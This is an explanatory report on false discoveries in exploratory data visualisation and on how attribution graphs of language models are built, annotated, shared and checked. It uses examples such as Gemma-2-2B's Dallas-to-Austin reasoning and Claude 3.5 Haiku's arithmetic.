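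*VizRec* (2018), which proposes a system for recommending charts, points out that standard corrections for multiple testing assume a list of tests fixed without reference to the data. In exploration, the result of one comparison often determines the next, which can raise the chance of a false finding well above what the usual calculation gives. If a history shows that an analyst examined 20 patterns, correcting for 20 tests chosen in advance could therefore be too weak.

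### Controlling false findings during the session

Zhao and colleagues built a system called AWARE that counts comparisons as people make them. By default, a chart of the whole dataset doesn't count as a comparison, but a filtered chart counts as a test of whether the filter makes a difference. Two charts with opposite filters placed side by side, such as high earners and everyone else, count as one test of the difference between them, which replaces the earlier test. A gauge at the edge of the screen lists every test so far with its result, and users can correct or delete any that don't match the comparison they intended.

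AWARE has to determine whether each result is significant immediately, before the total number of comparisons is known. One method halves the significance threshold after every test, but by the tenth test a result would need a p-value of about 0.005%, and the user would miss nearly all real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the results before it can determine which are significant, so a finding could stop being significant because the user later looked at something else, which would annoy her.

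The system therefore uses alpha-investing. The user starts with an allowance for error. Each test uses part of it, and each significant result adds some back, so a user who keeps getting significant results can go on testing. The method controls the quantity E(V) / (E(R) + η), where E(V) is the expected number of false findings, E(R) is the expected total number of findings, and η is a constant, often set to 1. Zhao and colleagues report that AWARE controlled false findings in experiments on real and artificial data.

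That control assumes the comparisons are independent, although charts of the same people or hospitals rarely are. The rules were designed for histograms, so they would need further work to cover the hospital scatterplot. They also depend on an honest user. If the hospital analyst deleted the latest-year comparison because she was "just looking", she would have more of her budget left for the finding she wanted. A shared history should therefore keep deleted tests and record when each was deleted.

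Another approach is to show people how uncertain each pattern is and let them decide. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task with many comparisons and paid them in a way that rewarded more caution as comparisons accumulated. They report that displays of uncertainty improved participants' decisions and led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction. However, the payments gave participants a clear reason to be careful, which an analyst hoping for a striking chart may not have.

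### Looking and believing outside the record

Even a perfect counter would count only the comparisons made in the tool. The hospital analyst might have seen a colleague's chart last year, tried some plots in a spreadsheet, or read a newspaper article about private hospitals. Any of these could affect which patterns she looked for. Zgraggen accepts that tracking every comparison may not be feasible, particularly because people may make some unconsciously.

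A correction based only on a count also treats all findings alike, even though some were more plausible to begin with. Thin staffing could lead to more returning patients for obvious medical reasons. If the clump had instead consisted of hospitals whose names begin with M, most people would rightly demand stronger evidence, even if the analyst had looked only once. Gelman and Loken argue more generally that a claim is more believable if it was likely before anyone saw the data.

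Zgraggen suggests that asking users to state their expectations before they see the data might be more promising than counting comparisons. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) gives this idea some support. A tool could save the stated expectation as the first entry in the history. The reader would then know whether the analyst had expected private hospitals to do badly, although the analyst could still write down a belief formed from an earlier look at the table.

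### What four remedies cost and catch

Researchers can check an exploratory finding in several ways, each of which catches different errors. They can test it on data they held back, write a plan before running the test, ask somebody else to analyse the data, or publish the branches of the analysis they abandoned.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Fewer records for exploring and testing | Patterns that arose by chance in the explored part | Errors that affect both parts of the data |
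| Written plan before confirmation | Less freedom to adapt, and a need for unseen data | Choices made to suit the result | A poor choice written into the plan |
| Independent reanalysis | Another analyst's time | Conclusions that depend on one person's choices | Coincidences in the shared data |
| Publishing abandoned branches | The reader's time and the analyst's privacy | Contrary views and unreported attempts | Looking outside the tool and forks never reached |

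*VizRec* calls testing on an independent sample the simplest and safest method. An analyst without new data can set aside half of the table before she starts, but Zhao and colleagues show that this makes differences harder to detect. In their example, a test on two groups of 500 records has a 99% chance of detecting a given difference. With 250 records per group, the chance falls to 87%, and the chance of detecting the difference in both halves is 76%.

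That comparison is somewhat unfair to held-out data, because pure noise has only a 0.25% chance of passing a 5% test in both halves. If the test on the full data had to meet the same standard, its chance of detecting the difference would also fall to about 87%, so splitting the data causes only part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues also object that with 25 hypotheses the chance of a false finding is still 6%, but it would be 72% without a second test or any correction.

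Held-out data lose their value if the analyst keeps going back to them. If a pattern fails in the second half and she adjusts the filter until it passes, she is exploring that half too. She can guard against this by writing a plan before she opens the second half. For the hospitals, the plan could fix the 100-bed cut-off, the three-year averages, the limits of the clump and a single comparison of ownership. A plan written after exploration and tested on the same table would offer little protection, since she would already know the answer.

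Neither remedy would reveal that private hospitals count returning patients differently, because the same error would appear in both halves. A second analyst who knew how hospitals report their figures might notice it. But as the football study shows, a second analyst may also disagree with the first in ways that are hard to settle, and one reanalysis covers only one of the many reasonable ways to analyze the data. The second analyst should preferably finish her own analysis before opening the first analyst's history.

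Of the four remedies, publishing the branches takes the least work if the software has already recorded them. The branches add no evidence about other hospitals or years, so publishing them can make a claim more or less credible but cannot confirm it. They are most useful for deciding which claims are worth the effort of the other three remedies.

### Exploration as a source of hypotheses

Some researchers object to judging exploration as a series of tests. They argue that analysts explore to find ideas worth checking, that a few false leads are acceptable, and that analysts would find fewer ideas if every look at the data counted against a limit. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) describes a workshop on forking paths that focused on the open-ended nature of exploration and discovery rather than the effect on p-values.

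The statistical analogy is also open to dispute. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) explains that the multiple comparisons problem arises because significance testing accepts a certain percentage of false positives by definition. Someone who looks at a chart without applying a significance threshold isn't obviously running a test. The paper also notes that the critics' argument implies that people exploring charts often do a rough kind of confirmation. Whether the multiple comparisons problem applies therefore depends partly on what people do with the patterns they find.

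Participants in Zgraggen's experiment had to report reliable observations about a wider population, so the error rate describes claims made with some confidence, not hunches. About a quarter of them said at some point that they would want to check an observation with a statistical test. Defenders of exploration could fairly say that the experiment stopped where a careful analyst would have started checking those observations.

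But many analysts never reach that stage. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, almost none of the people exploring census data tested whether the differences they saw could be due to chance. Most, including some with statistical training, did not consider that repeated looking made chance findings more likely. The statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory analysis, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed, according to *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018).

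The case for not correcting for multiple comparisons is much weaker once an analyst runs formal tests. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, argues that people increasingly cite fallacious arguments to justify testing without any correction. An analyst can reasonably decline to correct for every glance at the data, unless she then reports a p-value for the most striking comparison as though it were the only one she had made.

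False leads can also misdirect the rest of an exploration. One of Zgraggen's participants wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, then spent the rest of her session looking for things that might affect how quickly people fall asleep, such as stress and fitness. A replay of her session would show each step following sensibly from the one before, but it would not reveal that the first finding was noise.

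## What an annotated attribution graph records

The nodes and edges of an attribution graph represent a language model's internal steps on one prompt, whereas those of a history graph represent an analyst's actions. Software first computes a graph far larger than the published version. A researcher then explores the full graph, keeps a few dozen nodes and labels them. To check the published graph, a reader needs to know which parts the software calculated and which the researcher chose.

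### Replacing parts of the model with features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text. A block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things.

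*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains transcoders to imitate the MLPs using features, which are easier to interpret. The training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLPs' output and penalises it for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. The transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that a feature reads information at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest set, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features.

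When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest ones.

To make a graph, researchers correct the replacement model for the prompt they are studying. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this "local" replacement preserves the original MLP outputs by adding back the transcoders' errors. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because even a very poor transcoder would match with larger corrections. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement may also reach the same answer by a different mechanism.

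### Calculating an edge

The software next fixes the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, at its values for this prompt. It does the same for some scaling factors. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the amount by which the input to feature t would rise for each extra unit of activity in feature s, ignoring any route through other features. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes its threshold. With invented numbers, the edges into a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might look like this:

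| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Dallas feature | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Feature for foreign cities | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total input | | | 4.5 |

The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for likely next tokens. An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoders did not reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can see what it affected but not what produced it. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

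Fixing the attention pattern also means that the graph shows what information the model moved from one token to another, but not why. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues prompt the 18-layer model to finish the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. In the resulting graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, "DAG". They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method can't explain.

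Graphs with attention nodes partly fill this gap. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, can now add these nodes to graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), the nodes come with a list of the features that made the model attend from one position to another.

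The weights depend partly on the attention pattern, so the edge between two features can differ from one prompt to another. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Pruning

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the amount of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

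The usual open-source tool for making these graphs is the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence on the output reaches a threshold. If five nodes account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the influence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three and 0.6 keeps the first two. The library's PyPI page lists defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges.

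A reader who receives only the pruned graph can prune it further but can't restore what was removed. If the model also reached its answer by a route made up of many weak features, pruning may have removed that route before anyone looked at the graph. Circuit-tracer can save the raw graph as a separate file, and sharing it lets readers choose their own pruning threshold.

### Finding the Texas step

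Lindsey and colleagues give the example of prompting Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does the same.

An analyst starts by clicking features in the pruned graph. For each one, the interface lists the nodes with the strongest edges into and out of it, the passages that activate it most strongly, and the tokens it makes more or less likely. If most of the passages mention Texas, she might label the feature "Texas". She pins the features that seem important, and the interface copies them and the edges between them into a smaller diagram called a subgraph. She then groups features that seem to have the same function into a supernode and names it.

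In this way, Lindsey and colleagues found "Texas" features that led to "Say Austin" features, as well as shortcuts that ran straight from Dallas to Austin. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), a post from the same month, summarises the mechanism for a similar prompt as roughly Dallas to Texas to capital to Austin, with no shortcut. This is a fair simplification for a short demonstration, but a reader who saw only that chain would think the Texas step mattered more than it may have.

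A link in Hanna and colleagues' paper records one analyst's choices in more detail. It opens a graph for a reworded prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The link's address is about 950 characters long and lists 26 pinned nodes: three words of the prompt, 22 features and the output. Five supernodes contain 19 of the features, and the other three are ungrouped.

| Decision | What the link contains | What another analyst might do |
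|---|---|---|
| How far to prune | A threshold of 0.6 | Keep the default of 0.8 and see more nodes |
| What to pin | 26 nodes | Add weaker features, or error nodes to show what is unexplained |
| What to call a group | "Texas", for six features active at the word "Dallas" | Call some of them "Dallas" or "places in Texas" |
| What to group | Feature 15589 of layer 20 is in "Texas" at the word "Dallas" but ungrouped at the word "is" | Put both in "Texas", or neither |
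| How to describe the output side | A group called "capital cities / say a capital city" | Separate capital cities in general from Austin in particular |

The claim depends most on whether the Texas group's label is accurate. If its features respond to Texas in general, the model has an intermediate step, but any that respond mainly to Dallas are closer to a detailed reading of the prompt. Two of the six features are in layers 4 and 7, and features that respond to particular words are common in early layers, so a sceptical reader should check those two first. The reader can't judge the label without seeing the passages that led the analyst to choose it.

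Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is flexible. They group features that respond to similar text, have similar effects, or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. Their group for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it because it shared the aspect that mattered for their prompt. This may be reasonable, but it means that a supernode's name describes its role in the proposed explanation rather than everything its features do.

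Hanna and colleagues were also reproducing an earlier finding in other models, so they knew what they were looking for. This makes it less likely that they found a coincidence after trying many explanations. However, an analyst who expects a Texas step may be quicker to label an ambiguous feature "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a later attempt in which software forms the groups with fixed settings and logs its work, and people only approve a list of concepts.

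### Reading the graph file

A graph on Neuronpedia is a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* sets out the schema, which lists the fields a file must or may contain. In July 2026 the schema was still numbered 1.0.0, although it included fields for the attention nodes Neuronpedia had announced in April.

| Part of the file | Contents | Required? |
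|---|---|---|
| `metadata`: identity | A short name for the graph, the model's name, the prompt, and the prompt split into tokens | Yes |
| `metadata`: feature lookup | Where to find descriptions of the features | No |
| `metadata`: origin | Description, creator, time of creation, addresses of the transcoders, name and version of the program that made the graph | No |
| `metadata`: settings | Generation settings and pruning settings | No |
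| `nodes` | For each node, an identifier, feature number, layer, position in the prompt, type and label | Yes |
| `nodes`: extra values | The node's activity and its influence on the output | No |
| `links` | For each edge, its source, target and weight | Yes |
| `qParams` | The saved view | Yes, but it can be empty |

The identifier `20_15589_9` in the Dallas link, for example, means feature 15589 of layer 20 at position 9, where the word "Dallas" appears. A node's label is stored in its `clerp` field. The schema requires this field for every node but allows it to be empty, so a graph with no labels can pass Neuronpedia's automatic check.

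An edge's "weight" in the file, such as the 3.0 in the earlier example, combines the source feature's activity with the strength of its connection. A reader needs the source's activity to tell whether the weight comes from a very active feature with a weak connection or the reverse, but the file doesn't have to include it.

The saved view has its own fields. `pinnedIds` lists the pinned nodes, `supernodes` holds the groups, and `clickedId` identifies the node the analyst had selected. `sg_pos` appears to hold the layout of the subgraph. In the Dallas link, each supernode is a name followed by its members, so the list has no place for an analyst to explain why a feature belongs or to mark a doubtful member.

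### What a valid file can leave out

The fields that identify the transcoders, the pruning threshold and the program that produced the graph are optional. PyPI lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B alone, so someone who had only the prompt and the model's name would have to guess which set the author used. A wrong guess would give a graph with different features. A reader can still examine the author's result, because the edges are in the file, but needs the optional fields to run the calculation again and reproduce it.

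The schema also defines no fields for the order of the analyst's steps, groupings she tried and rejected, or the results of interventions. It has a field for the person or group who generated the graph, but not for whoever labelled it. The list of pinned nodes is ordered, and in the Dallas link it begins with the output. That may be the order in which the analyst pinned them, but the schema doesn't specify this, and the list has no timestamps.

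Suppose the analyst first called the six features "places in the South", found that this didn't lead neatly to Austin, and renamed them "Texas". The finished file would be identical to one from an analyst who chose "Texas" from the start. A reader might want to treat the two cases differently, because the first analyst chose the label partly to make the explanation work.

Authors have to report interventions outside the graph, which can make it unclear how the two connect. Hanna and colleagues describe an intervention on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but their chart of the results is headed "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". This may be only a mistake in the heading, but a field that stored each result with its prompt and settings would have made it easy to check.

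The schema does not forbid extra fields, and it explicitly lets authors add their own settings. A researcher could therefore include a full exploration history, or at least a list of rejected groupings, and the file would still be valid. Other people's software would probably ignore the addition until developers agreed on a format for it.

### Looking features up in an outside dictionary

A graph file contains each feature's number but not the passages that show what the feature responds to. Those passages are in a separate dictionary, which has an entry for every feature in a set of transcoders. The author can host the entries on her own server and put the server's address in the file, or use a dictionary on Neuronpedia and give the dictionary's name. With a Neuronpedia dictionary, the file stores the layer and the feature's index as a single number, from which software can recover both.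 For example, feature 5943 of layer 21 becomes 17,793,573.

That feature is one of the four in the Dallas link's "capital cities / say a capital city" group. It also shows that a feature's description can change while the feature stays the same. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia's older automatic labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method, which also uses the tokens a feature promotes, labels it "cities". Neuronpedia now shows the new method's labels by default when someone hovers over a feature in layers 16 to 25 of a Gemma-2-2B graph.

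The new label is clearly better, but such changes are a problem for a shared record. Labels that an analyst types are saved with her graph or link, but if she keeps a feature's default description because it seems good enough, later readers may see a different one. A Neuronpedia dictionary entry lists the method and the language model that produced its label, and has a button for generating a new one. The label in a graph file is a plain text field, with no separate fields for its source or date.

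If the dictionary disappeared, a reader would still see a group with the typed label "Texas" but could no longer read the passages that support the label. Someone with the transcoders could rebuild the entries by running the model on a large collection of text, although a different collection would give different passages.

Keeping a copy is safer. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* says that anyone can export Neuronpedia's data, including labels, but its *API and Exports* says that complete exports exist for only some feature sets and that readers can request others by email. An author could deposit the entries for her 22 pinned features with the graph, and these entries would take up very little space.

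A feature number is also meaningless without the right dictionary, and the Dallas example shows how easily a graph can be attributed to the wrong one. Hanna and colleagues say they made the graph with a cross-layer set of 2.5 million features. But Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page lists the linked graph under an older set from Google DeepMind, which has a separate transcoder for each layer and about 16,000 features per layer. The feature numbers in the link support the page's listing. None of the pinned features has a number above 15,589, which would be very unlikely in a set with nearly 100,000 features per layer.

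Hanna and colleagues may well have found a Texas step with both sets, but a reader who follows the link to check the graph in the text apparently sees a different graph.

### Sharing and annotating graphs

Anthropic released the tools for making these graphs in May 2025 and invited researchers to generate, annotate and share them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and within a few seconds gets a graph with its own web address. The user can share a subgraph by copying the address from the browser, or save it on the site and load it later.

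The address in circuit-tracer's interface records the pinned nodes and supernodes, and other software can read them from the address to run interventions. Hanna and colleagues write that the address contains all the information about the circuit, but the Dallas link identifies the underlying graph only by a short name. If Neuronpedia lost that graph, the link would still list the 26 nodes but none of the edges between them.

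Researchers who use other models or methods can upload their own files. If Neuronpedia has no entry for the model, the researcher has to create one. A validator points out errors, missing fields and optional fields the researcher could add. It checks only the file's format, so a graph with misleading labels can still pass.

People can also run circuit-tracer on their own computers and annotate graphs in a browser. They control-click a node to pin it, use an "Edit" button to label it, and hold down G while clicking nodes to group them. PyPI's page for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters, or 2B), Llama-3.2 (1B), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B), five sizes of Qwen-3 up to 14B, and Gemma-3 models up to 27B.

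Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) say in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the library can now handle any model in Transformers, a widely used collection of open models, if the user supplies a simple mapping. The user still needs transcoders for that model, and these are expensive to train. Outside researchers can't generate graphs of closed models such as Claude with it, so they have to rely on the graphs that the models' developers publish.

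Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs generated on Neuronpedia by June 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues reported over 7,000 that August. Neuronpedia's home page gave no newer total in October 2026. These figures include every generated graph, so they don't show how many people labelled a graph or shared one as evidence.

Authors who fill in the optional field for the program's version should also give the address of its code. Hanna and colleagues' paper, PyPI's suggested citation and PyPI's installation instructions each point to a different repository for circuit-tracer. Some of these may hold the same code, but a reader can't tell from "circuit-tracer 0.5.0" which repository's code the author ran.

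## Checking a mechanism claimed from a shared attribution graph

The Dallas graph supports the claim that Gemma-2-2B gets from Dallas to Austin at least partly through the intermediate concept of Texas. A second person can check a claim like this in five ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the author must share | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the view | A working link or the graph file | A caption or diagram that doesn't match the graph | Mistakes in the calculation or the labels |
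| Regenerate the graph | Prompt, model, transcoders, program version and settings | A wrong file or an unreported setting | A mechanism that exists only in the transcoders |
| Relabel and regroup blind | The evidence for each feature, without the author's labels | A label that fits the author's story better than the feature | Accurate labels on steps the model doesn't use |
| Intervene in the model | Feature numbers, positions, layers and strengths | A step that makes no difference to the answer | A mechanism peculiar to one prompt |
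| Try other prompts | Every prompt tried, and how the author chose them | A coincidence or a special case | Distortions common to all graphs made this way |

The weaker checks are still necessary alongside the stronger ones. For example, if the author mislabelled the features, an intervention on them may work for a reason unrelated to Texas.

### Reopening and regenerating the Dallas graph

The link in Hanna and colleagues' paper reopens their view in seconds. A reader can confirm that the view contains a group called "Texas", see which nodes the group influences, and read the passages behind its six features. But the graph apparently comes from a different set of transcoders than the one the paper names, as the previous section explained.

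The reader could settle the question by running the circuit-tracer library on the prompt with each set and checking which regenerated graph contains feature 15589 of layer 20 at the word "Dallas". With the right set, the edges should also match those in the file, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) came close to this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They used the same library and model with the older transcoders from Google DeepMind, and one of their examples is the same prompt without the opening word "Fact". But they were testing a labelling method, not trying to reproduce the published graph.

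Even a perfect match would show only that the record is accurate. If the transcoders misrepresent how the model works, they will do so in every run.

### Labelling the features again

A blind relabelling is much slower, and few readers will spend hours on somebody else's graph. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (November 2025) says an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt, but it takes that figure from a podcast, not a measurement. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of one to two hours. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) also describe the work as taking experts hours, and they hope to hand it over to a team of language-model agents.

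The Dallas link stores the groups and the pinned nodes in separate parts of the URL, so somebody could delete both parts before sharing it. The recipient would then read the passages for each feature and group the features herself. But she would still know the prompt, and anyone who reads "the state containing Dallas" will think of Texas. A stricter test would hide the prompt and mix the Texas features with features from unrelated graphs.

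Even specialists can mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it, but it responded to additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could discover such mistakes because they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for Texas can't be checked as exhaustively, because nobody can list every text about Texas.

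*Probe Prompting* gives an example closer to the Dallas claim. Neuronpedia automatically labelled one early feature "AssemblyCulture", while the paper's software labelled it "(texas) related". The passage that activated the feature most strongly was a Texas government document that mentioned Texas and Austin. The paper treats this as support for the new label, but one such document could fit either label.

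None of these studies measures how often two people would choose the same groups. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to score their groupings and left readers to judge whether they are sensible. *Probe Prompting* asserts that manual work produces inconsistent categories across researchers, but gives no figures and leaves agreement between raters to future work. Patel and colleagues compare the quality of human and automated groups, not whether the groups contain the same features.

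Agreement between analysts would be fairly easy to measure with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap used earlier for scatterplot selections. Suppose a second analyst's "Texas" group contains four of the author's six features and one other. The two groups share four of seven distinct features, so their Jaccard index is about 0.57. With a few dozen graphs and several analysts, researchers could find out which types of label are reliable and whether disagreements affect the claimed mechanism or only its wording.

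### Letting a language model do the labelling

Patel and colleagues' pipeline, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every step. The model first describes each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. Processing costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

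They compared its groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs that came with circuit-tracer. A language model wrote a summary of each group and took two tests. In the first, it had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate the group's features.

| Who made the groups | Picked the right feature | Picked the right passages | Features grouped per graph |
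|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first test favours the pipeline because it uses the same kind of written descriptions that the pipeline grouped features by. People also look at where a feature is active and what it connects to, so their groups may make sense for reasons the descriptions omit. The wrong options also came from features that nobody had grouped. Once the pipeline has grouped everything relevant, the remaining features mostly represent things like punctuation, which are easy to rule out. The second test is fairer, and it finds the human and automated groups about equally good.

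The pipeline also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, along with instructions to preserve intermediate steps in the reasoning and to prefer specific names such as "California" to general ones. Earlier experiments showed that labels can influence a human reader, and a language model that already knows the capital of Texas could be influenced in the same way. One could test this by replacing the Texas features with irrelevant ones and checking whether the pipeline still reports a Texas step.

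*Probe Prompting* relies less on descriptions. A language model proposes concepts and writes variations of the prompt, and the software records which features respond to which words. Fixed rules then sort the features into groups, for example by whether a feature responds to the same word nearly every time. A reader can trace each assignment to a rule, which makes the groups easier to dispute. But the designers tuned the rules by hand, and the method failed on a French prompt until they added French variations.

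### Suppressing Texas and adding California

An intervention tests whether the labelled step affects the model's output. Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. They then reran the Dallas prompt. At the word "Dallas", they multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They made both changes only in layers 16 to 21.

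| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | No more than 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | No more than 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The model's most likely answer changed from the capital of Texas to the capital of California, as the claimed mechanism predicts. Austin's probability fell to 8.7%, while the probability of "not" stayed the same. If "Sacramento" and "San" had taken probability from all the other words in proportion, Austin's would have fallen only to about 26%.

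Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features together, which weakens the result as evidence that the model uses a Texas step. Strong California features might push the model towards Sacramento and away from Austin whether or not it normally uses that step. Suppressing the Texas features alone would separate the two effects. Making equally strong changes to unrelated features would show how easily the model's answer changes.

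The strengths are also extreme enough that they may put the model in a condition it never reaches by itself. Setting activity to −4 or 10 times its usual level is therefore better evidence of what the features can do than of what they did on the original prompt. The description also omits which prompt the "original value" comes from, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. It is presumably the Oakland prompt, because the California features may have been inactive on the Dallas prompt, and multiplying zero by 10 would leave them at zero.

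Patel and colleagues report a gentler test on 100 prompts of the same type. They switched the intermediate group off or doubled its activity, without adding a rival state or country. Switching it off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it. This is better evidence that the model uses the step in ordinary operation. It doesn't show that the answer depends only on that step, and the graph by Lindsey and colleagues described earlier also had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

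### What happened to 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues ran similar experiments on arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, which they write as "_6" and "_9", leading to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The paths combine near the output to give 95.

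The researchers reversed the activity of one group at a time by multiplying it by −1. Reversing the "_6" group suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. The answer was still in the nineties, but it ended in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had added 9 to itself.

The 98 is limited evidence for the mechanism, because the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for the "_9" group. Suppressing that group should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore caution that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

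The less dramatic results are more informative. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the later size features but not the last-digit path. Together with the "_6" experiment, this is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, but it doesn't show exactly how the model computes a digit when part of the usual path is missing. A reader who heard only about the 98 would probably believe a simpler explanation than the experiments support.

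### Why the graph and the model agree only in part

These experiments test whether an effect goes in the expected direction, which is a fairly easy test to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once. They also try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which raises the problem of multiple comparisons. They acknowledge that their graphs imply much more detailed predictions than they have tested.

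In their broader measurements, the influence between pairs of features calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed far more in size than in direction.

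An attribution graph can mispredict the effect of changing a feature for at least two reasons. Transcoders may match the model's outputs by a different method, and changing one feature in the real model can alter the attention pattern and scaling factors that the graph holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed scaling explains much of the error in the predicted size of effects. Their experiments also keep attention fixed, so they can't detect effects that depend on the model attending to a different word.

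The diagram a reader sees omits more of the calculation than the full graph does. *Probe Prompting* calculated that, for the Dallas prompt, 72% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed through the features kept in the full graph, compared with 57% in a subgraph of 39 features. So even a successful intervention on the Texas group would leave much of the calculation unexplained.

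### Trying other cities

An explanation of one prompt might not apply to the next. Hanna and colleagues' Oakland graph extended the Dallas claim to a second case. Patel and colleagues used 100 prompts, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. Their pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. They checked the other three graphs by hand and found that two contained suitable features the pipeline had missed and one contained none.

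This is the best evidence here that the Texas step is not specific to one prompt. The interventions support it, and they worked even on prompts the model had originally answered wrong. But the 97% measures how often the pipeline finds a step that is there. The researchers counted only one graph with no intermediate features, so the study barely tested whether the pipeline reports steps that are not there. Prompts that mention Dallas but ask something unrelated to its state would test this better.

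*Probe Prompting* found that 25 of the 39 features from the Dallas prompt behaved the same way on the Oakland prompt. These 25 were mostly in early layers, averaging layer 6.3, while the other 14 averaged layer 16.4. The paper interprets this as a general early stage followed by a specialised late one. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the prompts share nearly all their words, and early features often respond to particular words.

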